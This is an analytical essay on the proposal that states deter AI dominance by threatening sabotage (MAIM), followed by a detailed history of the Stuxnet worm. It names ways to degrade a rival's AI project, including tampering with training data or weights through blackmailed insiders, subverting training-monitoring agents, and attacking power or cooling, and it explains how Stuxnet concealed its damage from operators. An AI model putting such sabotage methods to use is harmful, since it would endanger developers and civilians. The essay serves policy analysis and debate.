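# Sabotage, cyber operations and deterrence by mutual AI malfunction

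## Terms needed to judge sabotage between states

Sabotage between states is when one state deliberately damages another's project, often in secret. Governments have used it against weapons programmes for generations, and since 2025 strategists have debated using it against artificial intelligence (AI). Suppose that a state breaks into the computers on which a rival is training a new AI model and secretly spoils the result. Nobody dies, the building is undamaged, and the rival's engineers may spend months blaming their own code. The same state could have hit the building with a missile. Is the secret attack better than the missile strike, or is it only harder to hold the state responsible for it?

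Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that great powers will deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any attempt. They called this condition mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

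Their precedent for covert attacks is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 after it had reportedly wrecked about a thousand of Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges. Several news organisations have traced it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has openly admitted responsibility.

### What the rivals fear, and how near it is

Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one state had it, that state might invent weapons that no other state could counter. A state that built it and lost control of it would endanger everyone, including itself. A destabilizing AI project is one that rivals believe could lead to either outcome. Because the definition depends on what rivals believe, a project that isn't dangerous can still be destabilizing if its owner can't convince them that it is safe.

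Above all, the three want to deter intelligence recursion, by which they mean fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. They imagine a single AI that does world-class research at a hundred times the human pace, and then ten thousand copies of it working around the clock. Even if this sped up the field only tenfold, a decade of progress would fit into a year. They distinguish recursion from AI-assisted research, which people still direct, so it matters how much of the work AI already does.

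AI already does a good deal of AI research. In the September instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, claimed to have an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the November instalment, it estimated that its agents, AI systems that work through tasks by themselves, finish 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks unaided, up from 23% in March. They succeed far more often at monitoring a training run, the long computation on thousands of chips that produces a model, than at launching one (79% against 35%). OpenAI cautioned that part of the gain may come from researchers choosing different tasks to hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la …* (2026). The same article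 reports that the researchers who handle the first and largest stage of training credited people with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra, the company's September model. For its November successor, some of them described working out ideas in conversation with the company's coding assistant.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent about eleven weeks with the internal data and staff of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that the use of AI accounted for around 80% of the speed-up. METR also judged that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts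 of training, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative, so other people can check little of this. Since even assessors with inside access could only estimate the pace within a wide range, a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to do better.

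Tests outside the laboratories support the same conclusion, though how strongly is disputed. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports second-hand that METR's November update found the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, replies that such charts are based on tidy tasks with checkable answers, and that results on real work inside OpenAI and Google are much less impressive. OpenAI's figures partly support him, because its agents still fail more than half the time at real tasks of two to four hours. On the evidence of late 2026, AI-assisted research was well advanced, but intelligence recursion had not begun.

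### What a frontier AI project consists of

A frontier project, which aims to build the most capable models yet, needs chips, a data centre to house them, power, cooling, skilled staff and secure storage for the finished model. Each of these is vulnerable to disruption for different reasons.

AI chips are specialised processors. The leading AI companies spend far more on computing than on researchers or data. Few firms can make the chips, and their supply chains are long, so a saboteur has chances to interfere before the chips reach their buyer. Thousands of chips work together on a single training run. Some fail in normal use, so an operator who sees more failures than usual has no particular reason to suspect a foreign government.

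The data centre has the opposite weakness, because a building of that size shows up on satellite images. Hendrycks and colleagues hold that no existing defence can protect one above ground from hypersonic missiles. They think building it underground would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and that cooling it there would be a formidable engineering problem. The longer construction would also give saboteurs more opportunities, and once it ended they could still try to recruit staff and hack the software.

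However well guarded a data center is, its chips stop if they lose power, and they must be shut down or they will overheat if they lose cooling. The power plant may be outside the data center's fence and have a different owner with different security standards. It may also supply a town, so damage to it can harm people who have nothing to do with AI.

AI projects also depend on top researchers, who are scarce and slow to replace. *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, treats these researchers as a countable input to AI and describes the contest between American and Chinese models as in essence a contest for talent. Researchers also carry phones, hold passwords and have families, which gives an intelligence service ways to watch, bribe or blackmail them. A government cannot simply staff the project with its own citizens.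 Hendrycks and colleagues expect that a large share of the best researchers in an American crash programme would be Chinese nationals.

Training produces a file of numbers, called the model weights, which make up the finished model. A thief can copy this file, and a saboteur can delete it, alter it, or tamper with the training data beforehand. If the owner has kept a good copy elsewhere, deletion does little lasting harm, and the model may survive even the bombing of the data centre. Subtle corruption is harder to deal with. Training involves chance, and even the designers cannot predict exactly how good a model will be, so a disappointing one could always have an innocent explanation. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on this uncertainty to give the attacker cover.

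### Sabotage and its neighbours

Sabotage here means deliberately damaging or disrupting another party's project by digital, human or physical means. It is easily confused with espionage, theft and open attack, which states also use against each other's projects.

The heavy-water plant at Vemork in occupied Norway, which the Allies feared would help Germany build an atomic bomb, was the target of most of these acts within about a year. Norwegians with access to the plant sent details of it to London, which was espionage because they gathered information and left the plant running. In February 1943, Norwegian commandos trained in Britain committed sabotage when they slipped in at night and blew up the cells that produced the heavy water. Production resumed, and in November American bombers struck the plant in daylight, which was an open attack by identifiable armed forces.

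Theft differs from sabotage because it need not stop the rival's work. Soviet agents stole atomic secrets from Los Alamos, but the Americans could still build the bomb. Likewise, a state that copies a rival's model weights gains a model while the rival keeps its own. Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless place stolen weights on the same rung as covert damage to training runs in their escalation ladder, a list of measures in order of severity. That may be right as a guide to how angry the victim will be, but it groups together the different aims of catching up with a rival and setting the rival back.

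Secret acts can be covert or clandestine, terms that ordinary speech does not distinguish. A covert act is one whose sponsor can deny responsibility, even if everybody notices the effects. A clandestine act goes unnoticed altogether. Throwing a brick through a neighbour's window at night is covert, because the neighbour sees the broken glass but does not know who threw the brick. Slowly salting the neighbour's rose bed is clandestine for as long as the neighbour blames the soil. The victim of a covert act faces a problem of attribution, which means establishing who carried out or sponsored the act, while the victim of a clandestine act does not yet know that there is anything to attribute. A clandestine operation can become covert when it is discovered, as Stuxnet did when security researchers found it.

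A preemptive attack responds to a threat that is about to strike, while a preventive attack responds to one that may arise later. The usual examples of both are Israeli. In June 1967, with Egyptian forces massed in Sinai, Israel destroyed Egypt's air force on the ground, which its defenders call preemption, though historians still argue over how close an Egyptian attack was. In 1981 it bombed an Iraqi reactor that had not yet started up, let alone produced a weapon, which was prevention. Hendrycks and colleagues use both terms, writing of "preventive sabotage" when they define MAIM and of "preemptive attack" when they describe the dangers facing an American crash programme. The difference matters because lawyers and moralists have generally been far more willing to excuse preemption. An unfinished model cannot attack anyone, so ruining a training run will usually be preventive, like the strike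 the United States considered against China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

Three terms from international law bear on sabotage between states. *Unlawful intervention* means coercing another state, with or without force, in matters it has the right to decide for itself. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids the threat or *use of force* between states. An *armed attack* is graver, and Article 51 of the Charter permits the victim to use force in self-defence.

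Deterrence means discouraging an act before anyone commits it. Deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed, while deterrence by punishment threatens harm beyond the failure itself. A shopkeeper relies on denial when she chains expensive coats to the rail, and on punishment when she puts up a notice that she prosecutes every thief. The central threat in MAIM is mainly one of denial, since there is little point in paying for a project that rivals will disable before it is finished. It becomes partly one of punishment when rivals threaten to attack things unrelated to AI. Both forms require the other side to know of the threat. A government that blames a poor model on bad luck rather than sabotage has lost a training run without learning that anyone wanted it to stop.

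## How the threat of sabotage is meant to deter AI projects

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrive at MAIM in five steps:

1. If one state alone had superintelligence, the survival of other states would be at risk, whether or not the owner kept control of it.
2. Governments will recognise this while they can still act.
3. They are able to disable the rival's project.
4. The rival cannot protect the project in time.
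5. A government that understands all this will not bid for dominance, because it would be paying for something that others will wreck.

The opening step implies that the rival cannot reassure other states by promising to behave well afterwards, since by then nobody could enforce the promise. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to the first critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise of peaceful use. Adam Khoja is a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs.

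Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are calling for attacks on foreign data centres. In the questions and answers appended to their paper, they write that they are mainly pointing out an incentive that already exists, and that credible threats of low-level sabotage should be enough. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, writing as researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, complain that they blur a prediction that states will behave this way with a recommendation that states should. Delaney concludes in a later essay, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, that Hendrycks and colleagues make both claims. Their denial is partly fair, because much of what they propose would make attacks rarer. But a threat deters only if the state behind it is prepared to carry it out, so recommending the threat also means recommending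 that the state be ready to attack.

### From spying to open hostilities

The threatened measures form a five-rung escalation ladder that starts with espionage. A state needs espionage to tell whether a rival's project is destabilizing and where it is weak. This spying needs no new policy. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that intelligence services already watch rivals' technology, and military hackers already prepare to disrupt it, even when little is at stake.

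The next rung is covert sabotage. An insider, perhaps under blackmail, tampers with the training data or the weights, or hackers interfere with a training run so that the model performs worse. The paper also includes the theft of weights on this rung. One reader, defending the paper in a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, argued that the gap between a state's own AI and its rival's is what puts the state in danger, and that a stolen copy narrows the gap.

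An overt cyberattack might target a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant. The engineers could no longer mistake the sabotage for a fault in their own code, and their government would have a fair idea whom to suspect.

In a kinetic attack, the state destroys the data centre by physical force, for example with missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is probably unnecessary. In broader hostilities, the last rung, a state threatens or attacks things that have nothing to do with AI, or begins the older forms of escalation that lead to conventional and nuclear war. David Abecassis notes that the threat here changes from denial to punishment. He wrote *Refining MAIM* (2025) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

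Delaney adds three measures to these five rungs: hiring local criminals to cut a data centre's cables, repeatedly assassinating leading researchers, and setting off nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere that would ruin electronics across the United States. He expects China to become much less willing to act as the measures become more severe.

According to MIRI, a state has two reasons to escalate gradually. This gives the rival a chance to back down, and it lets the attacker find out whether a mild measure is enough. The attacker often can't know that beforehand, because nobody has much experience of sabotaging a frontier AI project.

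### Measures to keep the threat from starting a war

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the escalation ladder to be unsafe unless governments act. They first propose that rivals explain it to each other in advance. If both sides know that a cyberattack on a data centre is a response to a particular AI project, the victim is less likely to mistake it for the start of a general war.

Another proposal is to build large data centres in remote places. The idea comes from the Cold War, when some strategists wanted to keep nuclear targeting away from cities. A strike on a remote site would kill fewer people, and the victim's government would be under less pressure to retaliate. The power supply is a difficulty, since a remote data centre may still share a power plant with a town.

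"Superintelligence Strategy" also proposes that states leave their AI projects open to sabotage, the opposite of what an owner would normally do. If a government buried its data centres and sealed off its laboratories, rivals might conclude that it was about to seek dominance, and strike while they still could. A commenter who defended the paper went further, suggesting that a state could threaten to disable any large underground data centre before its owner finished building it.

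For the longer term, "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes inspection. Chips could report their location, and an AI system could examine the code running in a data centre and tell a rival state only whether the owner was keeping its commitments. Human inspectors would find it harder to protect commercial and military secrets, because they can't forget what they see. Eventually rivals might agree on joint off-switches, so that a state could stop a dangerous project without attacking it.

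Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage gives a state the leverage to demand inspection of a rival's AI projects. MIRI finds this circular, because a state needs inspection to know whether its rival has crossed the line, but gets inspection only by threatening to punish crossings it can't yet detect. On MIRI's analysis, the state could avoid this problem only by threatening assets not clearly connected with dangerous AI, which looks a lot like blackmail. The problem is less severe than MIRI suggests, since spies can learn something without inspection and a government may act on suspicion. Still, the threats would have to come before inspection, when each side knows least about the other.

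### Whether governments will feel threatened

How much power superintelligence would give one state over another depends on the size of its lead. Wildeford and Delaney point out that AI advanced at a manageable pace from 2022 to 2025, with China only about six months behind the United States, and that China could very probably steal the leading model if it wanted to. Delaney adds that nuclear weapons would be an obstacle to dominance. A state can keep its nuclear command systems off every outside network, and even an ingenious attempt to disable its arsenal might leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also question whether the winner of the race could completely dominate the losers. They define AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive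 field.

Michael Mazarr is a deterrence specialist at RAND, an American research institute with a long history in nuclear strategy. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he doubts that there will be any sudden leap to superintelligence. He expects it to emerge through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, and he expects many discoveries to take years to become usable products or weapons.

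Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a small lead may not stay small once intelligence recursion begins. If recursion made research ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of work at the old pace. Nobody knows whether recursion would speed research up that much, but a government doesn't have to be sure to feel threatened. The heads of leading AI companies say in public that AI may soon do AI research and that a temporary lead could become permanent, and a defence ministry can't plan on the assumption that they are wrong.

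A government might not plan for sabotage at all. Training AI models is a normal business, whereas Wildeford and Delaney call firing missiles at data centres "beyond the pale". Before mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) could work, governments would have to start seeing the training of some models as close to an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja think they will, and remark that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. That is true, but two atomic bombings and a decade of testing helped to change people's minds. Hendrycks and Khoja are counting on governments to be persuaded before anything comparable has happened.

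China is the most important case. Delaney writes that influential people there are more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, Chinese spies might report accurately what an American laboratory was doing while China's leaders failed to understand what it would lead to. Mazarr cites reports that Chinese experts regard the competition as gradual and don't expect a moment of great disadvantage. A government that doesn't expect a danger won't make threats over it, and its rival will notice that there are no threats.

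MAIM depends on AI's recursive self-improvement taking months or years. If it is very fast, Delaney notes, China might not react in time, and if it is slow, the United States might never gain a decisive lead for China to react to. Delaney thinks the intermediate pace is likely enough, and puts the chance that China will expect American superintelligence to disempower it at about 70%.

### The search for a red line

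A red line is a limit that a state warns its rivals not to cross. Hendrycks and colleagues give intelligence recursion as their main example. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, so rivals would have time to respond.

According to MIRI, a red line works only if a state cannot get what the line forbids without crossing it, and the other side can both explain the line and detect a crossing. A line against recursion would be hard to monitor, because in satellite images a data centre where AI systems are designing their successors looks much like one where they are writing ordinary software. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that rivals would need a good view of the inside, which is harder to get than *Superintelligence Strategy* acknowledges. AI Frontiers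 also published a reply by Hendrycks and Khoja.

The owner can also approach the line so gradually that no single step seems to justify an attack. MIRI calls this salami slicing, as do Wildeford and Delaney. It might happen without anyone intending it. In OpenAI's figures for 2026, the share of short research tasks that its agents finished unaided doubled between March and November, and a rival would have struggled to say in which month it should have objected. Drawing the line earlier, at models capable of recursion, doesn't help much, because a model trained to write better software will usually be better at AI research too, and developers can't reliably predict how capable it will be or how much they will improve it after training.

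Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a red line needn't be exact to deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never specified how destructive, and no rival appears eager to test the threshold. Laws also forbid "unreasonable" conduct without defining it, and people still obey them. Delaney offers a similar example. NATO has not said what a Russian aircraft must do before a member state shoots it down, but Russia would probably intrude more often if it knew that nothing would happen.

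These examples support the paper's argument less than it suggests. Everybody can see a national blackout, and radar shows an aircraft, so the uncertainty in both cases is about how much the other side will tolerate. With recursion, it is also unclear whether the act has taken place. A rival may not know, and the project's owner may sincerely deny it. Deterrence can work when the limit is vague, but it breaks down if neither side can tell whether the limit has been crossed.

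Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would be useless, and they expect rivals to define the threshold more precisely in continuing talks. If recursion turns out to be too late a warning, they would accept earlier thresholds. MIRI would start with an earlier one, limiting the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Chips can be counted, unlike research methods, but such a limit would also hold back many harmless uses of AI, and both governments would have to give those up to avert a danger that one of them may not believe in.

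### Can a deniable attack deter?

Wildeford and Delaney list attribution among the things that made nuclear deterrence work. A government under nuclear attack would know who had fired the missiles and where to fire back. With AI, they argue, it might never know. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong standard for MAIM. Nuclear deterrence rests on a threat to retaliate, whereas under MAIM a state acts first, so it has no attacker to identify. The project's owner doesn't have to know who would sabotage it either, because expecting sabotage is enough to make the owner think twice about starting.

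The reply answers much of the objection. Wildeford and Delaney were thinking partly of attacks carried out by AI, while MAIM is about attacks on AI projects. But the threat of sabotage can only deter people who know about it, so clandestine sabotage can delay a project without deterring anyone.

Hendrycks and Khoja also write that, where talks have failed, early attacks serve as a warning to the rival that it has crossed a line. Suspicion is not enough for this, because the rival has to know who is objecting and to what. Suppose an American company finds that someone has corrupted its latest model. It can't tell whether the culprit was China, Russia or a disgruntled employee, or whether the attack was a response to the model's size, its military uses or the automation of research. The company has reason to improve its security, but it doesn't know which activity to stop.

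One way round this is to threaten openly and attack secretly. A government could announce that it won't tolerate recursion, then say nothing when a rival's training run fails. It might not even need to attack. Delaney suggests that China could claim, truthfully or not, to have planted malicious code in American training runs, and that the United States might then be afraid to use its own models for sensitive military work. But a government that has published its intentions becomes the obvious suspect and will also be blamed for accidents. It gives up some of its deniability to deter rivals, which makes the lower rungs of the escalation ladder riskier for it than the word "covert" suggests.

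### How much the threat has to hurt

In an earlier critique of MAIM, Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller questioned why a state would give in to the threat, since it would lose its AI programme whether it gave in or ignored the threat and suffered sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection.

Some invented numbers show what is at issue. Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 to a government, that the project costs 5, that sabotage succeeds 90% of the time, and that staying out is worth 0. The government wins one time in ten and pays for the project every time, so racing is worth

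0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5.

Racing beats staying out, even though it will very probably fail. For denial alone to deter, sabotage would have to succeed more than 95% of the time. Now suppose that rivals also inflict a punishment worth 10 whenever the sabotage succeeds. On average that costs the government 9, and racing is worth

10 − 9 − 5 = −4,

so it stays out.

This result depends on the size of the prize. If winning were worth 1,000 instead of 100, denial alone would need to succeed more than 99.5% of the time. If it succeeded 90% of the time, the punishment would have to exceed about 106. The more convincingly *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that superintelligence brings total dominance, the more violent the threat needed to deter a determined state. MIRI makes the same objection without numbers, arguing that delay isn't a strong enough threat against a state that thinks its survival is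 at stake, so deterrence has to rely on the threat of punishment. MIRI also doubts that sabotage would end a project. If it only sets the project back, the owner can try again, and on the original numbers each further try is worth another 5.

The numbers also depend on a state being safe if it stays out. If its rival might win the race, and that would mean a loss of 100 for the state, halting looks worse, while racing keeps open a chance of getting there first. Assuming the punishment still applies and the rival's chances are unchanged if the state races and fails, racing becomes the better choice once the state puts the rival's chance of winning above 40%. A threat of sabotage therefore works best when the side making the threat also credibly promises to hold back. Delaney expects that if China were worried enough to attack American projects, it would probably agree to limits on its own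 projects.

The simple sum leaves out Hendrycks and Khoja's reply that sabotage only has to make the most dangerous method less attractive than a safer one, not persuade a state to give up AI. If slower research under human direction is worth 8 to the government and nobody threatens it, then a recursion worth 5 is a bad choice, and denial has worked without any punishment. This seems to be the best case for MAIM, and it explains why they tie the threat to recursion instead of to AI in general. But it depends on rivals being able to tell the two methods apart, which raises the problem of red lines again.

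They also argue that the threat forces an ambitious state to divert money from research to protection. This can backfire, because the expense deters the state only while the protection works badly. Suppose that protection doubles the cost of the project to 10 and cuts the success rate of sabotage from 90% to 70%. Racing is then worth 30 − 10 = 20, four times as much as before.

Governments don't make decisions by calculating expected value. MIRI acknowledges that cautious leaders might refuse a gamble they would probably lose, even when the average outcome favours taking it. Fear could just as easily lead them to take it. In the United States, private firms do most of the racing, and the government may hesitate to restrain them for fear of losing its only chance to win.

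If the milder measures don't deter states by themselves, deterrence must depend partly on the more severe ones. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that states will threaten quiet sabotage and seldom have to carry it out. However, a determined state might be deterred less by the prospect of a spoiled training run than by fear of what would follow if it continued the project.

### Whether anyone would believe the graver threats

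The owner of the project can also threaten retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader considering disabling an American data centre would have to weigh the risk of American domination against the risk of nuclear war, and might well choose to risk domination. The United States could strengthen this deterrent by committing in advance to massive retaliation. The commenter who defended the paper conceded the point and called this "effective hardening", since the threat would protect a data centre about as well as building it under a mountain.

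Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the chain. If China expects to be disempowered, he thinks there is about a 60% chance that it would attack seriously enough to delay American AI by at least six months. If it did, he thinks there is a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Combined with his 70% for the first step, this gives about 25% overall. He offers these as personal estimates and notes that they interact, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight. They still show that a chain of steps can be unlikely overall even when each step is plausible.

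Deterrence could fail at the last step because of American politics. A president might refuse to give in to a foreign threat because it would look weak, even if a settlement were in the country's interest. Delaney suggests that the government could get around this by slowing down and saying it was worried about safety, which might also be true.

### What sabotage could achieve in 2026

Deterrence assumes that sabotage would work. In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja argued that it would, because data centres are hard to bury, most laboratories have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a company in a race doesn't want to spend.

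Data centres are still the easiest part of an AI project to attack. A large one draws as much power as a city, and its heat and power lines can't be hidden. It is less clear how much a strike would achieve. Delaney describes AI computing as very centralised and fairly easy to destroy, while Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They can both be right, because stopping one training run may involve only a few sites, whereas preventing the next one means dealing with every large data centre in the country.

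Digital sabotage has a similar limit. MIRI notes that developers measure a model's performance constantly during training and can go back to an earlier copy if something goes wrong. OpenAI's agents are already fairly good at monitoring training runs, which should make slow interference harder to hide, although an agent that notices a fault may not recognise it as sabotage. But these agents also give attackers a new way in. They need access to the training system to monitor it, so a hacker who subverts one gains an insider's access without having to bribe an employee.

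AI that finds flaws in software generally helps both attackers exploit them and defenders repair them. But the owner of the most advanced project will have the best AI for this work, and its advantage would grow every week during a recursion. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues argued that a state which reached superintelligence before its rivals struck could prevent them from striking at all. Well before that point, hacking is likely to get harder just as rivals become most anxious to do it. They would then have to attack early, on poor evidence, or use missiles, which don't depend on who has the better AI.

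Some strategists would rather close the vulnerabilities than preserve them. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, as nuclear forces became able to in the Cold War. Mazarr would combine hidden and dispersed data centres with formal American and Chinese promises not to attack each other's AI. He argues that peace held in the Cold War because neither side could disarm the other by striking first, and that MAIM gets this lesson backwards by keeping both sides permanently ready to strike first.

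Hendrycks and Khoja would consider the RAND proposals dangerous, because a state that hardened its projects and refused to talk would confirm its rivals' fears. Yet a company would need much of that hardening anyway to keep out criminals and terrorists as well as the Chinese or American government, and it can't make itself vulnerable to only one of them. Delaney accepts this, and writes that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should advise AI companies against adopting the highest level of security, so that rivals can see what the companies are doing and disable their projects by hacking instead of with missiles.

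## Stuxnet and how far it resembles sabotage of an AI project

Stuxnet is the best-documented case of hackers damaging a state's strategic project. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counted the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant before and after the attack, and security researchers analysed the code in detail. Hendrycks and colleagues cite it as a precedent for "covert operations that degrade training runs", but the worm attacked metal rotors rather than a computation, and experts still disagree about how much it achieved.

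### How the worm damaged the centrifuges

Stuxnet targeted Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's centrifuges are tall metal tubes that spin about a thousand times a second to separate out the kind of uranium that reactors and bombs need. Iran's model, the IR-1, was an old European design that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had stolen, and it broke often. The control-systems specialist Ralph Langner explains in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that Iran coped by building centrifuges faster than they broke and adding a protection system that closed valves around a failing one so that the rest could keep running.

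The plant's control computers were not connected to the internet, so somebody had to carry the worm in. Stuxnet kept a log of every computer it had passed through. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), an analysis for the security company Symantec, used these logs to trace 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. The attackers infected one of these organisations three times between June 2009 and May 2010. Langner thinks that contractors who worked at Natanz then unknowingly brought the worm in on laptops and memory sticks that no guard challenged. Once inside, the worm searched for the computers that engineers used to program the plant's industrial controllers, the small computers that operate valves and motors, and used them to change the controllers' instructions.

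Stuxnet had two main versions. Somebody submitted a sample of the older one to a malware-checking service in 2007, but nobody understood at the time what it was. This version raised the gas pressure in the centrifuges by closing valves so that gas could flow in but not out, and it falsified the pressure sensors' readings so that the relief valves stayed shut. Before the attack began, it recorded 21 seconds of normal readings, then played them to the control room in a loop until the attack was over. It also monitored the centrifuges and stopped before they failed all at once. Langner infers that the attackers wanted the rotors to wear out early, because hundreds of them breaking together would have led Iranian engineers to the cause.

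The later version, from 2009, changed the speed of the rotors instead. About once a month it ran one of two routines. One lasted fifteen minutes and ordered the rotors up to 84,600 revolutions a minute, a third above their normal speed. The other lasted fifty minutes and ordered them to slow almost to a standstill and then speed up again, so that they passed through speeds at which a rotor vibrates and may crack.

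Langner found that this version did not replay recorded readings, although most accounts say that it did too. It used a cruder deception, suspending the controller's normal program. Because that program updated the display, the display would have gone on showing the last normal speed. Langner remarks that staff in the hall could have heard a bank of 164 centrifuges slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection.

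The rotors may never have reached the speeds set in Stuxnet's code. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) examined this in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, a report for the Institute for Science and International Security, which tracks nuclear programmes from Washington. They calculated from the programmed rate of acceleration that fifteen minutes was probably too short to reach the maximum speed, although a rotor might well break before reaching it. They also thought the slowdown might have ended before the rotors lost a fifth of their speed.

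The later version of Stuxnet, which changed the centrifuges' speed, spread much more aggressively than its predecessor. It exploited several Windows flaws that Microsoft had not yet repaired and used stolen digital certificates to pass as legitimate software. Spreading this way also made it conspicuous. A small Belarusian antivirus company found it in June 2010, and within months researchers in several countries were publishing analyses of what it did.

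### What Iran lost, and for how long

The usual figure of 1,000 centrifuges comes from Albright and colleagues, who studied the IAEA's quarterly reports. In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran removed and replaced about that many at Natanz, out of a peak of 8,692 installed. Officials close to the IAEA had said that up to 10% of the centrifuges failed in an ordinary year. At that rate the plant would have lost about 870 in a year, so losing 1,000 in a few months was well above normal. The damage was concentrated in one unit of the plant, where Iran disconnected 11 of the 18 banks of centrifuges between November and late January.

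The evidence that Stuxnet caused this is good but indirect. After an attack, the code returns the motors to 1,064 hertz, which a government official who followed Iran's programme had told the institute in 2008 was the IR-1's design frequency. The dates also fit a statement by Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, that "Westerners" had sent a virus to Iran's nuclear sites more than a year before November 2010. However, Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz had the motor equipment the code looks for, and they could not rule out a batch of badly made centrifuges as the cause. Iran's leaders had an obvious motive to play the damage down, and their accounts conflict. President Ahmadinejad said that hostile software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges, while Salehi said that Iran had caught the virus before it did any harm.

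There is less agreement about how much time Stuxnet gained. Langner estimates that it set Iran back two years, though he grants that nobody outside knows how many controllers it infected. In a follow-up in February 2011, quoted by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Albright's institute said that the attack delayed the plant's expansion but did not "even delay the continued buildup" of low-enriched uranium. Output had risen during the months when the centrifuges broke. The political scientist Jon Lindsay, quoted in a Cato Institute article, concludes that Stuxnet "at best" temporarily slowed the rate of enrichment. The same article gives Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium as 839 kilograms in 2008 and 8,271 in 2013.

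The most sceptical verdict is that Iran gained from the attack. *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) calls the evidence of damage "circumstantial and inconclusive" and argues that the 2009 version was neither very effective nor well timed. According to a summary in Physics Today, *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013), she also argues that the worm exposed weaknesses that would otherwise have stayed hidden, and that the number of centrifuges grew after its discovery.

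These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A plant can lose 1,000 centrifuges and still produce more uranium than before if it has enough spares. *Iran's Nuclear Setbacks*, from the United States Institute of Peace, describes Stuxnet as apparently Iran's biggest problem, but also reports that the number of centrifuges in use rose from 4,000 to 5,000 by late 2010. The rising stockpile doesn't prove that Stuxnet failed either, because the stockpile might have risen faster without it, and nobody can check that. The loss of about 1,000 centrifuges is fairly well supported, some months of slower expansion are likely, and two years looks like the longest plausible delay.

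Inspectors regularly visited the plant that Stuxnet attacked, yet outsiders still could not determine how much the attack achieved. No inspectors count an AI project's failed training runs, so a state that sabotaged the project might not know whether it had delayed its rival by a week or a year, or whether the sabotage had caused the rival's next disappointing model.

### The spread, and the sponsors

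By 29 September 2010, the worm had infected about 100,000 computers in more than 155 countries, roughly 60% of them in Iran, according to Falliere and colleagues. They could count only machines able to contact the attackers' servers, so the real total was probably higher. They called the infections outside the intended targets "collateral damage". On most of those computers the worm lay dormant, because it attacked only controllers with a particular configuration.

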